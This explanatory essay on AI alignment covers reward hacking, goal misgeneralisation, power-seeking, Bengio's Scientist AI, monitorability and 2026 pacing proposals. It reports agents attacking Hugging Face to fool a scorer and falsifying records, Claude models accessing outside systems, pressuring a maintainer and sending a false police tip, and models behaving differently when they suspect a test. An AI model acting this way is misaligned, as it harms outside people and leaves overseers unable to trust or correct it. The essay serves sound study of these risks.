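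This is a practical argument for human text, which provides something to learn at every word. The second channel also matters for conduct, because Turing's teacher can use it to tell the pupil what to do and why, while an agent that learns only from rewards has to infer what its developers want from a number. Turing still thought the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil.

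### Testing the proposal on a fitness reward

Silver and Sutton keep a role for people. A user would state a goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a second network would turn it into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. They suggest that a little human feedback could steer a lot of independent learning this way.

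Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind. But Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the proposal leaves out the hardest part, namely a reward that is safe to maximise. His examples include an agent that straps the user's step counter to a paint shaker and one that drugs the user to increase sleep. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Let the reward be

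$$r = w\,\frac{\text{steps}}{10{,}000} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{hours of sleep}}{8}$$

where user feedback sets the weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

| What the agent does | Recorded steps | Recorded sleep | Reward, $w = 0.5$ | Reward, $w = 1$ | Reward, $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user | 9,000 | 7.2 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shakes the step counter | 50,000 | 7.2 hours | 2.95 | 5.00 | 0.90 |
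| Sedates the user | 4,000 | 12 hours | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

If the user complains about the shaker, the system can lower $w$, but no weight makes honest coaching the best choice. Shaking the counter scores higher than coaching at every weight above zero, and sedation scores highest at zero. Capping the steps at 10,000 narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Byrnes calls the same system with a hundred signals "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because a clever way of choosing among rewards doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

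If the reward directly included the user's satisfaction, the agent could increase its reward by making the user fitter, but also by flattering the user, hiding bad news or, if it were powerful enough, using threats. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he did not claim to have the answers. He and Sutton rely on correction. They argue that if an agent that makes paperclips started to cause distress, people's reactions would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set each other goals and revise them when someone exploits them, but admit that it guarantees nothing. They also expect slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast such an AI could improve itself.

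Byrnes accepts that correction works today. Developers train an agent, see it do something silly, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' correction as an obstacle and plan around it, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. He forecasts that the change will come rather sharply, but the argument about rewards doesn't establish this. It does establish the weaker conclusion that the proposal moves the alignment problem into the choice of reward without solving it.

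### Sutton's argument against central control

Sutton has a broader reason for not wanting people to fix the goals of AI. In talks in 2025 he compared calls for central control of AI with calls for central control of people. He thinks the demand to control AIs comes from fear of outsiders, and he responded to the idea that they threaten us by saying, "They don't even exist yet." He argued that human societies do well when individuals with different goals cooperate through trade and shared rules, and badly when an authority imposes one goal on everyone. He thinks AIs with their own goals could join a cooperative society.

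Byrnes answers with the example of the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have profited from trade with the people already there, but many found it more profitable to kill or enslave them and take their land. Cooperation is reliable while each side needs the other or can hurt it. If AIs became far more capable than people, people would depend on the AIs' goodwill, as many retired parents depend on their children's and all pets depend on their owners'. This often works, but only because most people care about their parents and pets.

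Sutton's worry about concentrated power is serious, since whoever sets the goals of very powerful AI could abuse that position. But it is an argument about who should shape AI's learning. Many independent developers could each take care over the goals their own agents develop, without a central authority.

### Knowing more does not settle what to want

A hopeful reader might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to work out good goals without help. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued against relying on this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The standard description of a rational choice shows why. An agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

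$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after that action and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values it. Learning about the world improves $P$. Nothing in the formula makes $U$ change as well.

Byrnes illustrates this with a man called Ahmed, who is queueing for ice cream. Anyone who watches him learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want some. Most people are slightly inclined to copy others, which Byrnes attributes to social drives that an artificial agent would lack unless someone built them in.

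The thesis rules out the comforting assumption that intelligence by itself makes an agent good. But it concerns only what is possible, and does not imply that dangerous goals are likely. A trained network also has no separate parts for $P$ and $U$, so the same training may change both.

### Many goals lead to the same intermediate steps

An AI with a strange goal could cause harm even if the goal were modest. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and later Bostrom argued that very different goals share some useful intermediate steps, called convergent instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing changes to one's final goal. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that must help a user learn Spanish over five years. Money would help it hire tutors, pay for research into language teaching or bribe the examiner, so it could have a reason to send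 out copies of itself to earn or steal as much as possible.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this. For example, an agent might have to either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the values of the four states are drawn at random from the same distribution, there is a 75% chance that the best state is one of the three. If the agent can choose among 99 states by staying on, the chance is 99%. Most possible goals therefore favour staying on, even though none of them includes survival.

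However, developers don't choose goals at random, and trained networks seldom behave optimally. Turner has since warned against reading the theorem as a forecast about trained systems. The argument is strongest for the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, which would accept short-term losses to pursue distant outcomes. An agent that only had to improve somebody's Spanish over the next hour would gain little from acquiring a fortune.

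### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent runs from left to right past obstacles and gets a reward when it touches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end.

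Two goals fit this training perfectly, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end". Both earn the same reward on every level, so training on more levels of the same kind can't favour either one. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. Its skill had transferred to the new levels, but it had learned the wrong goal. The orbit-predicting network failed in a similar way.

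This is goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking, where the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. Varied training helps, and the agent did much better when the researchers moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels. But developers must think of the variation beforehand.

Byrnes adds a reason why such errors may resist correction. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by a learned estimate of future reward, because the reward itself comes only after it acts. That estimate can conflict with the actual reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be intensely rewarding, and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward. We admire this in people, but a developer who relies on reward to control an agent would have cause to worry, because the agent could protect its learned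 goal in the same way.

### Does capability generalise further than alignment?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combined several of these points in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022). He expects that at some stage an AI's capabilities will start working in many new areas at once, while the training that had made it behave well will stop working. He called this the sharp left turn.

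Soares's reason is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs. An agent with a false theory of bridges will build bridges that fall down, whatever it wants them for, so different learners are driven towards the same accurate beliefs. Nothing comparable drives them towards the goals their developers intended, since an agent with a different goal can be just as successful by its own standards. His main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. The resulting intelligence took people to the Moon, but people also used it to invent contraception, which lets them avoid having descendants. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, Byrnes expects the problem to become severe for AIs that can keep learning by themselves without limit.

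Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Evolution shaped only the genes that build a brain, and could not change what each person learned during a lifetime. Once people began to pass knowledge down through culture, their learning far outpaced evolution. Developers, by contrast, train the whole network directly and can examine and retrain it at any stage. This is a good answer for a model whose training stops before release, but a weaker one for an agent that learns continually from its own experience, because that agent would again learn faster than anyone corrects it.

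The experiments on shaping also complicate Soares's contrast. Training Claude on ethical advice improved its conduct well beyond giving such advice, and training other models on insecure code worsened their conduct well beyond coding. These results suggest that conduct can generalise about as readily as skill, though not always in the direction developers want. However, none of the experiments involved an AI much more capable than the people who trained it, which is the situation Soares has in mind.

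### Values learned from human text

Perhaps the best reply to all these arguments is that language models don't begin with an empty $U$. They learn from text in which people praise kindness, keep promises and feel ashamed, and they come to behave somewhat as people do. Byrnes largely accepts this for current assistants. He points out that in pretraining, a model that sees what a person wrote next directly acquires a tendency to write it. He thinks that when such a model acts kindly, this is some evidence that it has a disposition like that of the people who wrote the text.

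The tendency is shallower than a person's character, since the same model can also play a misaligned AI when told to, as GPT-5.2 did. Even so, such a model has a good character for post-training to bring out, which an agent with no pretraining and no imitation would lack. Silver's company presents leaving out human data as a way past human limits, but doing so also removes the best current reason to expect decent behaviour. Silver and Sutton concede one related drawback: an AI that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

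### Would a wiser AI be kinder?

Some philosophers expect moral understanding to grow with intelligence. If there are moral truths, an agent that is very good at discovering truths should discover those too, and some philosophers hold that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could outsmart humanity would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals, whereas an AI that pursued a foolish goal forever would have to be intelligent only about means.

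They are right that an intelligent agent could question its goals. But it would need a standard for judging them, and it would start with the values it already had. An agent that cared only about paperclips might ask whether its goal was worthwhile and conclude that it was, because abandoning it would mean fewer paperclips. Byrnes cites a discouraging human case, in which therapy meant to teach empathy to psychopaths seems to have taught them to fake it. Moral knowledge may well grow with intelligence, but philosophers have not settled whether the motivation to act on it follows, and it would be reckless to build a powerful agent on the assumption that it does.

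Elon Musk has proposed a goal that might avoid the difficulty. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be one that was as curious as possible and sought the truth about the universe. He argued that it would spare humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He pointed out that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a goal as specific as curiosity, so the plan skips the problem of alignment. Even if the plan worked, an AI that found people interesting might not want them to be free or happy, just as biologists who find fruit flies fascinating still keep them in bottles. A curious AI might also find a world of its own design more interesting than ours. Truthfulness is a good trait in an assistant, but an agent whose only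 goal is truthfulness has no reason to protect anyone.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

These arguments all concern systems that want something. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would prefer to scale understanding and leave the wanting out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part of it would propose theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over them:

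$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process could cause an explosion. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, an explosion is impossible, and under another, which has a probability of 10%, the chance is 50%. The answer is then 5%, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would answer zero.

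The Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it is true. A language model that imitates people can learn from them to deceive others for gain. Bengio's system is meant to explain why a person might say something deceptive, without being disposed to say it itself.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system, with about $30 million from donors. The system's first intended use was as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The threshold would have to be very low, because even a tiny risk per action adds up over a long task.

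A guardrail also needs understanding in the most demanding sense, which is transfer to new cases, because the plans that matter most will be ones nobody has tried. A predictor that was accurate only on familiar cases, like the orbit network, could miss the danger. Bengio's design tries to avoid this by representing rival theories explicitly, but there are so many possible theories that a real system could only approximate the sum over them. Silver and Sutton would presumably also object that a scientist has to run experiments. Bengio and his colleagues answer that the system could calculate which experiment would be most informative and leave people to decide whether to run it.

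The main objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, feed back the result and repeat. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this, because customers pay for finished work. Bengio's group accepts that technical design can't prevent it and that laws or agreements would have to. A careful company could run the agent with the guardrail in place, but someone with a copy of the predictor could leave the guardrail out.

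## The 2026 incidents and the case for monitoring capability growth

A guardrail like the one Bengio proposes helps only if it is in place before an agent can do serious harm, so developers need to know roughly what their next system will be able to do. That is hard to forecast even when training goes to plan. In 2026 several AI companies learned what their agents would do only after the agents had acted on real computer systems.

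### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

Prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, and accuracy on a single step of a task may improve smoothly too, but success on a long task can still arrive suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power:

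| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who tests the 70% model 100 times has only an 8% chance of seeing it succeed even once. The developer might reasonably report that the model can't do the task, even though after a few improvements it usually can.

The same assumptions give the length of task, in steps, that a model with accuracy $p$ completes half the time:

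$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

This length is about 7 steps at a 90% success rate per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula is only a guide.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. An answer to a sum usually gets no credit unless every digit is right. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same models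 improved gradually with size. On one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right about what causes many of the jumps, but this is only partly reassuring. An all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an intruder who completes only 19 of 20 steps has not broken in. A gradual score helps a forecaster only if someone has already identified the dangerous task and found a good way to measure partial progress on it.

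Where those conditions hold, forecasts can be accurate. In 2023 OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But Lourie and colleagues later found predictable improvement on only 39% of the tasks they examined. A forecast based on pretraining may also miss what post-training adds.

Another method tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The economics blog Noahpinion puts the doubling time at about seven months, which means the length slightly more than triples each year. Planners can use this trend to estimate roughly when agents will manage a week's work, but not to predict which dangerous skill will come next. For example, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that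 had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), an ability no one could have predicted from task lengths.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records.

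Within five days the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's (2026) account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had reported in late July that they broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by accident, because nobody could exploit the flaw they were given. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not earned. Most of their joint effort therefore went into making cheating look legitimate.

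Better protection for the answers would do little to prevent a repeat, since these agents could already produce them.

The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. When it began, 533 agents were already exchanging messages, and over 90% of them joined in. The reasons they gave included the value of the cheating research and a general wish to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. This is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score, although an agent with an impossible task had little to lose.

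About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained at least one false record of what the agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out larger ones that were better hidden. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts, so records falsified to fool the scorer can mislead them too.

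The behaviour looks like reward hacking on a large scale, but METR did not investigate how training had produced it. OpenAI's safeguards were also outside the agreed scope. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report. METR has called for companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers trace the worst ones to their causes in training. METR reported in October that OpenAI had not monitored some of its training runs at the time, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

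### Incidents at Anthropic and a model that OpenAI withheld

The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills and deliberately gave the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real harm.

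*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for closer review, which found no others as serious. Such searches are useful for establishing what happened, but they come too late to prevent it. The missed case dated from January and came to light only in August.

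A month later the company published a broader report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During evaluations and ordinary internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. As Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two months it took to detect and report the error "unacceptable".

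OpenAI caught one problem before release and in September shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Testing can therefore lead a company to hold back a product it wanted to sell. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. By then it was also saying that the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

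### When a model suspects a test

Decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra depend on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

An invented example shows the danger. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, the evaluators will measure a rate of

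$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 20\% \approx 1.8\%$$

If the model suspects a test in only 10% of its real tasks, it will misbehave in about 18% of all real tasks, ten times the rate the evaluators measured.

The real effect could be much smaller. A model may consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same way when it has the same thought during real work. Anthropic looked for a stricter sign in Mythos 5.2: internal activity suggesting that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Outsiders would need that estimate to correct the test results.

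Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their scores substantially. A false description moved the scores in the opposite direction from a true one.

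This may explain why Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less once its prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour, since that line also revealed what the test was about. On closer inspection, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions and seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. It improved mostly on traps that were easy to recognise.

Evaluators could respond by making tests more realistic, or by monitoring models in real use, where there is no test to recognise. But monitoring is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's researchers report that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected in May. Monitors read the model's written reasoning, among other things, and penalties in training can make that reasoning less informative.

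### Would better understanding have prevented these failures?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. Had they known this, they could have submitted their answers within hours and would have had no reason to break into anything. A more accurate picture of the scorer would have prevented the attack, but it would not have removed the disposition behind it. The agents would still have cheated successfully, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

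Better understanding among the people involved would have helped more. If OpenAI had known that some of the tasks were impossible, it could have removed them, and if it had noticed the messages, it could have stopped the agents days earlier.

Ignorance played a larger part in Anthropic's four earlier cases. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this description false. A model that recognised it was dealing with real systems might have stopped, if it was disposed to stop.

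In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI rebuilt the July test as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 in it again. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

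This could be a failure of transfer, in which the model could state a fact but did not use it when acting. Similarly, researchers could read the board from the Othello networks' internal activity, but the networks did not reliably use that information when they learned something new. Alternatively, the model may have represented the harm well but given the task more weight. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Clearer reasoning would fix the first problem, while the second would need training on conduct.

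The result also suggests another risk of test awareness. A model that is quick to believe it is in a simulation may treat real people as if they were simulated.

More understanding would probably worsen the deception reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, because deceiving someone well requires a good model of what that person believes. Working around a restriction also requires some grasp of what it blocks. Whether or not Soares is right that capability outruns alignment, most of these incidents involved agents that were skilful enough for their tasks and used that skill to do something nobody wanted.

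### Proposals to pace the frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (as quoted by the consultancy SmarterX). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, whose remark about prediction and understanding is the classic argument for scale.

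The signatories asked for the tools to slow AI development, such as ways to verify that other companies and countries are keeping to an agreement, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world needs to control its pace. Mowshowitz reproduces the company's statement on his blog thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

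Amodei went further in September, proposing evaluators with employee-like access inside every company, joint control of the pace of development by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued limits on chip exports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Its most novel part is a speed limit that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

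The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. While a company waits, its older model goes on helping. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast, a wait of $W$ days sets the company back by

$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days. With a 90-day wait, a model that speeds up research by 20% costs the company 15 days, and one that triples the speed costs 60. The rule therefore costs little while AI contributes little, and more as the feedback it is meant to control gets stronger. It also caps the number of generations that can build on one another in a year, at about four for 90 days and 26 for 14 days.

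The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

### Whom would a slowdown serve?

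The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, gets rules that serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a company worth over a trillion dollars a very small share of its income, but could put a small rival out of business. A leading firm also benefits if the rules make it harder for others to catch up, and a company that writes the first draft of its own regulation can choose which practices count as safe, often ones it already follows.

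But the speed limit would first bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Anthropic's delay to its next model also has a commercial cost. The 14 days are weaker evidence of good faith, because they are a fraction of what Amodei recommends for everyone. Whatever Amodei's motives, the charge doesn't show that the rules would be bad. Legislators could reduce the danger by exempting developers below the frontier and barring companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators.

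Delay has downsides for everyone else too. Amodei came to AI from biology, hoping it would speed up the search for treatments, and he rejects a general pause partly because of such benefits. If AI does bring forward a cure, some people who might have lived will die during each month of delay. This harm is hard to estimate because doctors and scientists can keep using the current model while the next one is delayed. It also has to be weighed against the accidents that the extra time might prevent, and nobody has a reliable figure for those.

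Another objection is that careful companies would lose ground to careless ones. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others wait, so none wants to slow down first. Amodei gives the same reason for refusing to stop outright, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A law could solve the problem among American companies but not between countries, so the signatories of the July letter ask for an international effort.

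Enforcement would also be difficult. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that frontier AI depends on massive computing infrastructure, which complicates monitoring. Large data centres are hard to hide, but what a company does inside them is less visible. An inspector would have trouble telling whether engineers had used the newest model or the previous one to write a piece of code. Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap.

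### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The case for a speed limit is weaker if AI is not yet accelerating AI research. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

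AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose programming takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The remaining 60% takes as long as before, so a project that took 100 days now takes 64, and the team works only about 1.6 times as fast. If the team spends most of its time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, the gain is even smaller.

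Other evidence points the other way. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International).

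Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't strictly contradict the October report. Help from AI could account for much of the recent progress while the overall rate stayed steady, if other sources of improvement were contributing less. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between, or an executive may have been more willing to claim success in an interview than the company was in a technical report. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because each company measures its progress differently. A legal speed limit would need a common measure to determine when a new model was strong enough for the waiting period to apply.
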